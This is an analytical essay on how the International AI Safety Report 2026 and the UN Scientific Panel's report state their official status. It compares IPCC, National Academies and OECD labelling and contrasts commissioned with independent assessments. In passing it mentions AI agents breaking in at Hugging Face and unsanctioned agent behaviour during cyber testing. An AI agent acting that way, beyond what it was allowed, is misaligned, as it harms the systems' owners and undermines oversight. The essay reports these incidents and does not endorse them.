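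Unclear status may suit the governments involved. A government can present the report as the work of an international panel that included its own nominee when it likes a finding, and quote the disclaimer when it doesn't. China, India and the United Arab Emirates all sent nominees to Bengio's panel, and some of the countries involved might have stayed away if that had implied approval of the text. The United States sent nobody. It is not among the 29 countries named in the report's front matter, and that list appears complete because Bengio's website also gives the number of nominating nations as 29. On the day of publication, TIME ran the headline "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report". This makes "support" sound like a vote on the findings, but for the other countries it had meant proposing an expert.

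A report can be clear about its official status and still keep reluctant governments involved. Nearly every government in the world has taken part in the IPCC for decades, even though the IPCC states on each report's cover how far their agreement goes.

### How launch statements change the picture

Far more people read a press release than a disclaimer, so the wording of the press release probably does more to shape how the public sees a report's status. Accounts of who wrote the Safety Report do not match.

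- In the report, Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of over 30 with guidance from over 100 experts.
- In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the release from the chair's office, the report "brings together" over 100 experts in one paragraph and is "authored by" over 100 in another.
- On the chair's own website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give "full discretion" over the content to the independent experts collectively, and the only experts the summary has mentioned are the 100 contributors and the governments' nominees.

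The last version is the most damaging because, if the nominees had shared discretion over the content, people chosen by governments would have helped decide the text, which the organisers deny. The GOV.UK page on the 2025 edition has the same fault. Its opening summary describes a report "written by 100 AI experts including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations". Further down, the page describes a report written by a "diverse group of academics", with no government influence over the content. Only the second account fits the published procedures, but the first is at the top of the page.

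The word "representatives" adds to the confusion because Bengio and colleagues use it for the nominees on their advisory panel, who gave only technical feedback. The UN Panel's members, who did decide their text, state that they are not representatives of any government. Calling Bengio's advisers "nominees" throughout would avoid the confusion.

The findings also changed between the report and the press release. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. According to the release, systems became able to complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both can be true, since a system may complete short tasks reliably and long ones only occasionally, but a journalist who read only the release would report a figure several times larger. The release also describes malicious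 actors who "actively use" AI in cyberattacks, but omits the report's reminder that the evidence comes from AI companies.

Another version of the International AI Safety Report press release adds a statement by Vaishnaw, taken almost word for word from his foreword. News agencies therefore received his views on openness and access to data as part of the launch of a report that recommends no specific policies.

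The UN's launch had different problems. In the press release of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, said that the report had put certain realities "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The realities he meant were that the benefits of AI go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. The Panel's members did not describe their findings this way. They judged published studies, which is different from verifying them, and no outside experts reviewed their text before publication. They also write that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field needs "a commitment to revision", so they evidently expect to set aside some of their findings.

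Co-chair Maria Ressa's statement in the same release also goes beyond the report. She calls the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. The executive summary mentions possible catastrophic outcomes, but whether a risk is too high depends on what people are willing to accept, and the members did not include that judgement in the report. Ressa is entitled to her opinion, and the release attributes it to her, but a co-chair's quotation in an official release looks like a finding.

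The release also calls the members "independent of any government, company or institution". In the report, the members say only that they serve in their personal capacities and do not represent anyone. A member who works for a company can truthfully say this, but can hardly claim to be independent of any company.

Secretary-General António Guterres separated his own views from the Panel's findings better than most. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he summarised the report, then announced a lesson of his own and told governments, "Do not wait." He left the room before the co-chairs presented the findings, "in full respect for the Panel's independence". Journalists could therefore tell his advice from the Panel's assessment. But he also called the Panel an "authoritative reference point", and when the head of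 the UN says this, many people will conclude that the UN stands behind the report, despite the disclaimer.

### Labels that already work

#### The climate panel's three words

The IPCC has the most developed labelling system. Under its procedures (IPCC, 2013), a text's label depends on how closely governments have examined it.

| Label | What governments did | Usual text | Description on the cover or first page |
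|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Agreed on every line | Summary for policymakers | A report "of" the IPCC or its working group |
| Adopted | Agreed section by section | Longer part of a synthesis report | A report "of" the IPCC |
| Accepted | Agreed that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through the lines | Full scientific chapters | Accepted "but not approved in detail" |
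| No label, technical paper | Commented on drafts | Short paper drawn from earlier reports | Reviewed, but not considered for acceptance or approval |
| No label, supporting material | No formal review | Workshop proceedings, databases | Not subject to formal IPCC review |

The great strength of this system is that the cover of a 1,000-page volume can state that governments accepted it without approving its details. But "accepted", "adopted" and "approved" mean nearly the same in ordinary English, and readers are unlikely to guess that approval is the strictest. For example, the AI policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report* (2025), recorded the UK ministry as having "adopted" Bengio's 2025 edition, which in the IPCC's sense would mean that officials had agreed on it section by section.

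Approval also gives governments some power over the chapters underlying the summary. After governments accept the chapters, authors may still change them to keep them consistent with the approved summary, but must list the changes in writing. The IPCC defends the process in a public factsheet (IPCC, 2021), saying that authors take part in the line-by-line discussion and make sure that changes to the summary fit the underlying report. A government that has agreed to every line also finds it hard to dispute the summary later in climate negotiations. Critics reply that the wording can be weakened to whatever the most reluctant delegation will accept.

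Approval also takes time. The IPCC allows five to seven working days for a synthesis report with a 5 to 10 page summary and a 30 to 50 page main text, which is 5 to 12 pages a day. The UN Panel's report has nearly 40 pages from the executive summary to the last chapter. The Global Dialogue in Geneva lasted two days, so governments could not have adopted the report there in the IPCC's sense even if the Panel's mandate had allowed it.

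The notice on a workshop paper can be short. Members of the organising committee wrote the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) to prepare participants for a pair of workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026. The IPCC's chair and his team edited the paper, but that did not make it an IPCC report. Its first page carries a notice that the IPCC has not endorsed, approved or reviewed the document and that the views in each section are those of individual authors alone. The page also gives the date of the version, 5 February 2026.

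A workshop report can look like an IPCC report when it isn't one. *AR7 Idea Generation Workshop* (De Meyer, Steller and colleagues, 2024) has "AR7" in its title, which is the usual abbreviation for the IPCC's seventh assessment report. Its front page, however, names the six authors and one reviewer, with their employers, and states that the UK government funded the project but does not necessarily endorse the views in it. Readers can also see that the reviewer and the lead author both work at University College London, and can judge how independent the reviewer is.

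#### Consensus reports and proceedings in the United States

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government and public, sort their publications by what contributors agree to. A consensus study report gives a committee's joint conclusions on a defined task, usually with recommendations. Proceedings record what people said at a workshop, and neither the other participants nor the institution endorses it.

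According to the National Academies (2016), independent experts comment anonymously on every report, including workshop summaries, and check among other things that the text stays within its task. So a workshop summary can pass a rigorous review even though no one but the speakers endorses it. The IPCC does not formally review its workshop material. Any statement of status should therefore list review and endorsement on separate lines.

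The National Academies have a third class of document, in which individual experts publish their perspectives to stimulate discussion. The Academies state that these "are not publications of" the institution, but the next line reserves copyright for the National Academy of Sciences. An institution can evidently own a text that it declines to call its publication, and the UN's position on the Panel's report is close to this.

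#### GOV.UK's "independent report"

The GOV.UK manual defines an independent report as one that the government commissions and a non-government organisation writes. An editor can therefore apply the label without asking whether officials commented on drafts or had to approve the result. "Research and analysis" is a broader label that covers work the government conducts, commissions or has no part in. A "policy paper" sets out the government's own position.

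GOV.UK labels the May 2024 interim report in Bengio's series as "Research and analysis" and the full report, published eight months later, as "Independent report". The commissioner, chair and written procedures were the same for both. Both labels fit the definitions, so the change probably reflects an editor's choice more than any change in the project. However, a reader comparing the pages could conclude that the first report was less independent.

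Editors also apply the label loosely. *Document type*, a technical page on how GOV.UK classifies its content, counts 4,451 pages of this type. One of its examples is public health advice from the UK's chief medical officers, who are government advisers. Readers can use the label to rule out a policy paper, but they can infer little else from it.

#### The OECD's working papers

OECD working papers carry a standard warning not to report them as the official views of the organisation or its member countries. In Lane and Saint-Martin (2021), a paper on AI and jobs, this warning appears just below the words "For Official Use", a marking about who may handle the document. On the page before, an OECD director authorises publication, which does not make the paper's opinions the OECD's.

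Help from governments doesn't change a paper's status either. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity, Distribution and Growth* (2024) was developed in a joint project with Italy's treasury and received comments from delegates to an OECD committee. It still carries the same warning, and the economists who wrote it take responsibility for all remaining errors.

The series title is a less reliable guide to a report's official status. The OECD publishes both policy papers and working papers as "OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers", so a citation that gives only the series does not show which kind of paper is cited.

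The OECD uses a narrower disclaimer on texts that its members have agreed. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces a legal instrument and may contain other material, and the disclaimer covers only the opinions in that other material. Readers can therefore tell which part of the document has official status. A report with ministers' forewords needs the same distinction.

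None of these systems has a label that exactly fits either AI report. The International AI Safety Report is closest to the IPCC's technical paper class, because government nominees and outside experts reviewed it and no government considered it for acceptance. The UN Panel's report resembles a consensus study report from the National Academies, but without outside review or recommendations.

### A model status statement

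Since no label fits, the authors have to describe the report's status in words. The IPCC's rules for workshop proceedings are a good starting point. Organisers must list the participants, state who prepared the text and when, say whether anyone reviewed it and, if so, who, acknowledge all funding, and explain that permission to hold the meeting does not imply endorsement of the results. British ministries have similar rules for commissioned research. The Department for Work and Pensions asks authors to state that it commissioned the work and to acknowledge the role of its staff.

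An assessment of AI also needs to state what its contributors endorse, since "consensus" has several meanings, and when the authors stopped adding evidence. The publication date is a poor substitute for the latter. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face happened within two weeks of the UN report's release, and a reader needs to know that the Panel's account of AI agents predates the break-in. Dates on websites can also be wrong. The Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) gives the 2026 edition's publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early.

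The statement could read as follows, with the words in italics to fill in:

> **Status of this report.** *Commissioner* asked for this report in *month and year*. *Funders, with amounts,* paid for it. *Number* people wrote it, and *person or body* decided the final text. *Groups of reviewers* commented on drafts, and their comments and our replies are available at *place*. [*Body* has accepted, adopted or approved the findings, which means *definition*.] or [No government or international body has approved the findings.] The writers endorse *every finding, the general conclusions, or publication only*. Reviewers do not endorse the report. We considered evidence up to *date*. Forewords and launch statements give only the views of the people who wrote or made them.

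For the International AI Safety Report 2026, the public record allows this much:

> **Status of this report.** The UK government commissioned this report after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A team of over 30 people wrote it and jointly decided its content under Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists, 24 senior advisers, people from companies and civil society, and nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on drafts. The process did not include approval by any government. The forewords give only the views of the people who signed them. The funders and amounts, the comments on drafts and the replies to them, what the writers endorse, and the latest date of evidence are not public.

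Four items are missing from the report by Bengio and colleagues. It mentions governments that "supported" the work but not what each one gave. It also lacks the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses. Publishing these would be laborious, but the IPCC does so once a report is final. The disclaimer covers what contributors need not agree with, but readers still do not know whether the writers agreed to anything beyond being listed by name. The front matter also has no closing date for evidence. The dated developments on its opening page are from 2025, which suggests a date late that year, but the chair could state it in one line.

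If anyone had the power to stop or delay publication, the statement should include that too. An OECD-style line naming the person who authorised the release would be enough.

Commissioners may dislike printing "no government has approved the findings" a few pages before a minister's foreword. But OECD members have for years accepted a blunter notice on papers that their own delegates helped to improve. A commissioner that agrees with the findings can say so in a response published under its own name after the report appears.

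The statement should go on the first page after the title, and the press office should copy one sentence from it, unedited, into every launch text. For the Safety Report, that sentence could be "A team of over 30 people wrote this report with guidance from over 100 experts." This is correct and about as short as the press release's version.

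## How do government-commissioned assessments differ from independent expert ones?

Governments that commission reports choose the subject, the deadline and often the audience. Each of these choices can affect the findings even if no one edits the text, so a reader who knows who requested and adopted a report may still not know whether the request changed what the experts wrote. Comparing commissioned reports with ones that no government requested gives some idea of how large this effect is.

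Reports on AI range from wholly official to wholly private. In the most official, civil servants write about their own work, as in the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber testing. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's preliminary report, but outside experts wrote them. Stanford's AI100 is further from government because a university runs it.

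Researchers start independent assessments themselves. In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper assesses the evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less, and proposes policies. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

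| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report | AI100, third report | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | Stanford University | The authors |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Seven domains, without military AI | 12 standing questions, including on dangers and social effects | One scenario and its consequences |
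| Policy advice | None specific | Ruled out by the mandate | Some | Three priorities with detailed measures |
| Rhythm | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Every five years | A single paper |
| Intergovernmental audience | AI summits | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | None |

### What the mandate allows

The clearest difference is in the advice they give. Bengio and colleagues recommend no specific policies, and the UN Panel is not allowed to. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated their own research, and placing independent auditors inside some of those companies. They also suggest rules on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and preparing to pause particular work in data centres.

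A government-commissioned report can include policy advice if the government wants it. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed the Panel, had a mandate that allowed recommendations. It spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN Information Center in Washington. So the two main reports give no policy advice because of their instructions, and a different commissioner could give different ones.

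Government mandates also exclude some subjects. The UN Panel had to leave out military AI, and the International AI Safety Report has no section on it either. The Stanford panel had no such restriction. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's 12 main conclusions that military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Chan and colleagues consider how a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and how rivals who feared this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. A diplomat who read only the two official reports would learn little about this possibility, although it may be the one that most concerns her government.

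Independent experts can also have mandates, though not from governments. The AI100 panel has to answer the project's standing questions and compare developments with the previous panel's assessments. These requirements make the series useful for tracking change over decades, but the panel could not have devoted its whole report to one scenario, as Chan and colleagues did.

It is hard to keep description separate from advice. In a chapter on governance, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical". It lists existing venues, such as the AI summits and standards bodies, then describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting such a dialogue. The wording is mild, and the panel presents the platform as complementary to the other venues. But the panel is a UN body recommending talks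 at the UN, and an advocate would have written the same thing. Chan and colleagues are more open about giving advice, and write "should" when they think governments should do something.

The gap between evidence and advice is widest where the evidence is weak, as it is for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues rely partly on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Better AI systems add to the research workforce, while new discoveries become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, with research fully automated and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within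 about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, because better AI would not help much if experiments needed ever larger machines. They have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as three-month training runs, would delay progress. They still conclude that governments should prepare urgently.

That conclusion may be right, but it requires a judgement about harms as well as evidence. Suppose that being caught unprepared would do 100 times as much harm as preparing. If preparation would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intelligence explosion is above 1%. If it would prevent only a tenth, the chance has to be above 10%. Scientists can estimate the probability and perhaps the effectiveness of the measures, but they have no special authority on how bad it would be to delay new medical treatments or to give a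 government the power to halt research. Chan and colleagues raise both of these concerns, and warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

A commissioned panel can leave ministers to weigh the drawbacks, but ministers may not do it. Independent authors can show how they would weigh the drawbacks, and readers who weigh them differently can then see where they disagree.

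### The same experts under different rules

The September paper has 22 authors, eight of whom also had some part in the International AI Safety Report 2026. Bengio chaired the report and Hinton was a senior adviser. Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry were in the writing group, and Sören Mindermann advised the chair. Alan Chan and Anton Korinek reviewed drafts informally. Readers can therefore compare what several of the same people wrote when commissioned and when working independently.

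Bengio and colleagues mention the idea of an intelligence explosion only briefly in their executive summary. They write that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems speed up AI research. They do not say which is most likely. Seven months later, Chan and colleagues wrote entirely about the possibility of an intelligence explosion and asked for attention "at the highest levels of government leadership".

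The commissioner is only one possible reason for the change. New evidence had also appeared. For example, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The earlier text also had to satisfy many reviewers, and some of its writers may consider an intelligence explosion unlikely.

The September paper, by contrast, was written by people who chose to write it, which introduces a bias that commissioned panels largely avoid. Researchers who think a scenario is far-fetched seldom spend months on a paper about it, so most of the literature on any dramatic scenario comes from people who take it seriously. Having authors who are famous or come from varied backgrounds does not correct for this. The General Assembly requires a balance of disciplines and regions on its panel, so specialists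 in agriculture and children's rights had to agree on the text with specialists in loss of control. The panel's members may still have missed things, but they did not all start with the same concern.

Four of the 22 authors list an AI company as an employer (Korinek lists Anthropic beside his university). Their companies would have to comply with the paper's proposed reporting rules, which is some evidence that the four are sincere. But the rules would apply most strictly to frontier developers, and large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than competitors that are catching up. The employers are printed under the authors' names, so readers can take them into account.

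Bengio works on both government-commissioned and independent assessments, and tries to keep his roles apart. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) at the launch of the Safety Report, he discussed its findings as chair. Then, speaking as a researcher, he said that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI, as they had on nuclear risks. He could put such views in writing when he co-signed the September paper. This is probably healthy, since a chair with strong opinions needs somewhere other than the report to express them, but it depends on readers noticing which role he is in.

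### Who can see unpublished tests?

The two main AI reports do not differ in their use of secret information. The Safety Report is a synthesis of existing research, and the Panel's mandate is also to synthesise and analyse existing research. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the first version of the Safety Report relied only on published sources and had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data, or for collecting views from the public. Their paper, which has 24 authors, followed a workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford's Martin School.

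Much of the current information about what the most advanced AI systems can do, and how people use them, belongs to the companies that make them. This seriously limits a report on those systems. Peer-reviewed research cannot fill the gap, because researchers often publish important work without peer review to get results out faster.

Authors from the companies did not fill this gap in the data either. Chan and colleagues cite published documents from the companies or outside testers for their figures on automation. They write that much of the data needed to judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely exists only inside the companies. To estimate *r* properly, for instance, researchers would have to know how each developer divides its spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably know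 their own breakdowns, but having one of their employees as a co-author does not give a paper the right to print them.

Officials are in a better position when their institute runs its own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute does. The institute also houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat, and Pouget and colleagues considered its expertise a significant advantage for the report. But the staff who organise an assessment cannot simply give its writers confidential results, because a developer may have shared them on the condition that they stay private.

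Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries, organisations that would collect companies' test results and usage data, then combine and anonymise them for scientists to use. Companies would need clear rules on what happens to the data, and scientists would have to remember that conflicts of interest can affect what a company chooses to share. Two years later, Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter approach, with standard reports to governments and outside auditors. They found that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the AI systems that companies use internally or do not specify what companies must report. They cited two models for placing supervisors inside companies: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

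Access to unpublished tests depends on legal powers and contracts, which assessors don't gain just by being commissioned by a government or by being independent. Governments that want assessments to cover these tests would have to write access into law. Until they do, official and private reports will mostly draw on the same documents.

### Speed and audience

Independent assessments are not always faster than government-commissioned ones. The AI100 panel, the slowest of the four, reports once every five years, while the UN Panel finished its preliminary report three months after its first meeting. That report, released on 1 July 2026, cites data from 28 May. Chan and colleagues used more recent sources, citing documents from the month they published.

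Bengio's team needed more time because it consulted more people. The report's opening page of key developments covers 2025, and the report appeared in early February 2026. Commissioned bodies use the Key Updates and the UN's thematic briefs to try to work as fast as independent ones, and they can succeed. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, the same month that Chan and colleagues discussed the incident in their paper.

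Governments give the reports they commission a place on the agenda, which independent authors cannot get by working faster. The UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings, and the Panel's report informed the meeting. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the launch on the day of release, listing the seven domains and quoting both co-chairs at length (in English, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Chan and colleagues had no such meeting to present at, and they thank a colleague for providing a Chinese translation.

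Reports can have influence without a place on the agenda, and having one doesn't guarantee influence. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the UK government published in 2006. Nobody had arranged for the UN to use it, but the UN incorporated it into its own work because it was good and came at the right time. This offers only limited encouragement to independent authors, because one of the world's larger governments had commissioned the review, and that probably did as much to get it noticed as its quality.

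### Do commissioners change the findings?

Governments have the most control over an assessment when they must approve its text. At the IPCC, 195 governments have to agree on each summary for policymakers. Pouget and colleagues report an accusation that this process has produced overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. They think the danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, such as when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios.

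Approval by many governments could weaken an assessment's wording even if each government rarely objects. If each has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a strongly worded sentence, and one objection is enough to weaken it, the sentence survives about 74% of the time with 30 governments and about 14% of the time with 195. This example is simplified, since authors can persuade a delegation to drop its objection and some governments want stronger wording.

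Governments did not have to approve either of the main AI reports, so this criticism does not apply to them. It would apply to a future UN report that governments had to agree on, and it would matter more there than it does for climate reports, because the questions governments most want answered about AI are about the future.

Governments have a milder influence on two other bodies. At IPBES, the biodiversity platform, governments help decide the objectives, scope and outline of an assessment before the experts start. They also approve its summary, though in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES authors may use indigenous and local knowledge, as well as government reports and other material that has not been peer reviewed. Pouget and colleagues write that this flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. At UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation,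 governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but approve nothing. The General Assembly appoints the committee and later acknowledges its reports in resolutions.

The IPBES case is probably the most useful one for readers of the AI reports, because governments there have much of their influence at the beginning, which is also when they influenced the AI reports. The Assembly excluded military AI before it had appointed any members of the Panel. The governments at Bletchley wanted evidence on general-purpose AI, and Bengio's series has never covered systems such as facial recognition or social media recommendation algorithms in their own right, although Pouget and colleagues note that these already have large effects on society. Experts could not have restored these subjects even with complete control over the text.

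Detecting influence on the wording is harder. The natural method is to compare drafts from before and after officials saw them and check whether the changes go in one direction. Researchers can do this for climate reports, because the IPCC publishes drafts and comments, but not for either AI report. In Bengio's series, the chair controls the text, which limits what officials can do to it. But the UK wrote that rule on its own, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and could reverse it.

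Comparing the official reports with Chan and colleagues gives a rough check on whether governments toned the reports down. If they had, independent experts should sound much more alarmed about the same risks, but they sound only somewhat more alarmed. The UN Panel warns of possible catastrophic outcomes and writes that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Chan and colleagues also name human extinction as the extreme case. However, Bengio is an author of both, so the similarity may reflect his own consistent views.

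### Why the United States is missing

The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, is not among the 29 countries that nominated experts for the 2026 Safety Report. It had supported the previous edition, which named the Department of Commerce. At the launch in February, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to put its name to the final version. The Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, and no official explanation is public.

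American officials may have withdrawn because they disliked the content. They withdrew after seeing drafts. If the organisers published the officials' comments, readers could check them to see whether this was the reason.

The other explanation, for which there is more evidence, is that the government was retreating from international bodies in general. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the report came out. Uma Kalkar, whose organisation runs events on AI safety, told Axios that Americans did attend them, though not always from the government. In her view, the US was not ignoring the subject, and the question was who was ready to discuss it "in those specific multilateral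 spaces".

The vote on the UN Panel supports this reading, because there the United States did give reasons, and none of them concerned what the experts might find. The General Assembly had created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. When the 40 names came up in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and registered its "strong objection". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

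The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. According to *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, a version of a wire report published by the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not record a vote. This reveals little about their views, since delegations are often absent and states that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote.

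Ukraine abstained for a reason unrelated to the American argument. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all the names together, so a government that objected to one person had to either accept him or withhold support from the other 39. Mexico's representative regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the whole list.

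Several governments that voted yes also said what they expected of the Panel. The United Kingdom asked its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. China wanted capacity-building, or helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure, to be central to the Panel's work. Neither request is an instruction, but the Panel has to present its report to these governments every year and will keep the requests in mind.

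The American objection is partly mistaken, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and its mandate does not let it recommend regulation. The worry that the UN will use a scientific panel to gain a larger role in governing AI is more reasonable, because the Panel included a sentence, which it could have left out, suggesting a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers.

Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the UN Panel, the most that any country may have. At least nine of the Safety Report's writers work at American universities, and American companies reviewed its draft. The reports therefore draw on ample American expertise but lack the support of the US government, which has the most power over the leading developers. Any effort to compel those companies to share their test results would have to come mainly from Washington.

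### The 2024 plan for two tracks

The division of labour between the two main reports resembles a plan that Pouget and colleagues published in August 2024, when the UN Panel was still only a proposal in a draft agreement. They argued that no single organisation could produce a good international assessment of AI, because the requirements conflict. Including every country slows the process. A broad scope wins support from governments that care more about economic benefits than about risks from advanced AI, but it makes the text less coherent and gives delegates more to argue over. Scientists need independence to be rigorous, but policymakers are more likely to accept findings they helped to write.

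They proposed two processes, each suited to part of the job. The UN would produce a broad report on the risks and benefits of AI, written over several years with deep involvement from governments, much as the IPCC does. A separate body would publish at least one report a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control that text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The two bodies would have formal links, such as a written agreement or observers at each other's meetings, but would not wait for each other or harmonise their findings.

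The faster report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues scored three candidates on competence, independence, robustness against political disputes, and global inclusiveness, and none met every criterion. The network of national AI safety institutes, then newly announced, had close links with industry but represented a small group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD was the most competent, though China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, was the strongest on independence and inclusiveness, but its funding often came project by project.

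| Proposal in August 2024 | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A broad UN report | Yes, covering seven domains |
| Governments help to write the UN report, over several years | No. Experts write it alone, every year |
| A yearly expert report on advanced AI | Yes, and narrower in 2026 than in 2025 |
| A permanent home for the expert report | No. The UK still provides most of the secretariat |
| Wider international participation in it | No. 30 countries advised on the interim report in 2024, and 29 had nominees in 2026 |
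| Access to data beyond published sources | No mechanism |
| Formal links between the two | Shared experts and citations. Neither report's front matter mentions an agreement |

Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, mainly so that two different processes could supply different things, political support from the UN's and speed from the other. There are now two reports, a broad one from the UN Panel and a narrower one from Bengio and colleagues, who reduced its scope partly to complement the Panel's. But the UN chose a model much closer to UNSCEAR, in which the Assembly appoints the experts and governments do not approve the reports, so both reports are now written by independent experts and governments have no stake in either text. Pouget and colleagues had considered the UNSCEAR model and thought it would work less well for AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and has much less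 to do with economic competition.

This was still a reasonable choice. The IPCC typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. A UN panel starting in March 2026 on that schedule would publish in 2031 at the earliest. Under some of the extrapolations that Chan and colleagues cite, which they call tentative, AI systems would be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. An approval process would also have given the United States a say over every line of a report by a body it wanted the Assembly to reject. Pouget and colleagues themselves conceded that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, because other attempts had not gained the same traction.

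The UN also kept a separate political stage, the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the findings after the experts have finished instead of negotiating them beforehand. This protects the text from political bargaining. After only one meeting, in Geneva, it is too early to tell whether this approach persuades governments as well as joint drafting would have.

The warnings about coordination have held up best. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN not to rely too heavily on the expert report for its account of advanced AI, because countries that had no part in that report might then reject the UN's account too. Ressa herself has said that the Panel relied on the synthesis by Bengio's team. Nobody appears to have objected on those grounds so far, perhaps because the preliminary report was prepared in only three months. The objection would be harder to answer in 2027, when the Panel is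 due to publish its first comprehensive report after a full year's work.

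## How do readers interpret these reports?

Many lawyers, journalists and officials learn about assessments from other people's descriptions. Bengio and colleagues write in the Safety Report that the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". But *International AI Safety Report published*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, calls the text "the work of an international Expert Advisory Panel" and attributes the findings to that panel. Readers who relied on this summary would believe that governments' nominees had written the report, and might expect those governments to stand by it.

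Readers can easily mistake the advisory panel for authors. The contributors page lists the panel directly after the chair and before any of the writers. The preprint listing for Bengio and colleagues' report credits "Yoshua Bengio and 91 other authors", almost three times as many people as the writing team. The total of 92 equals the sum of the chair, 33 writers, two planning advisers, 24 senior advisers, and one nominee for each of 29 countries and three international organisations. If the organisers did count this way, anyone who cites the preprint is naming the advisory panel as authors.

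### Whom outsiders credit

Sixteen outside descriptions, four of the Safety Report and twelve of the UN Panel's report, give an idea of the range of interpretations. They are a small sample of English-language pages, and three seem to carry text from the same news agency, Reuters, so there are probably fewer than sixteen separate readings. They show which misunderstandings occur but not how often.

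Governments get the least credit. Of the four descriptions of the Safety Report, only the one by IISD, a think tank that works on sustainable development, mentions that the UK government commissioned it. None of the four treats the findings as British policy, although the report carries a Crown copyright line. The Australian Department of Industry's page on the report comes closest to the authors' own account because it credits "independent experts".

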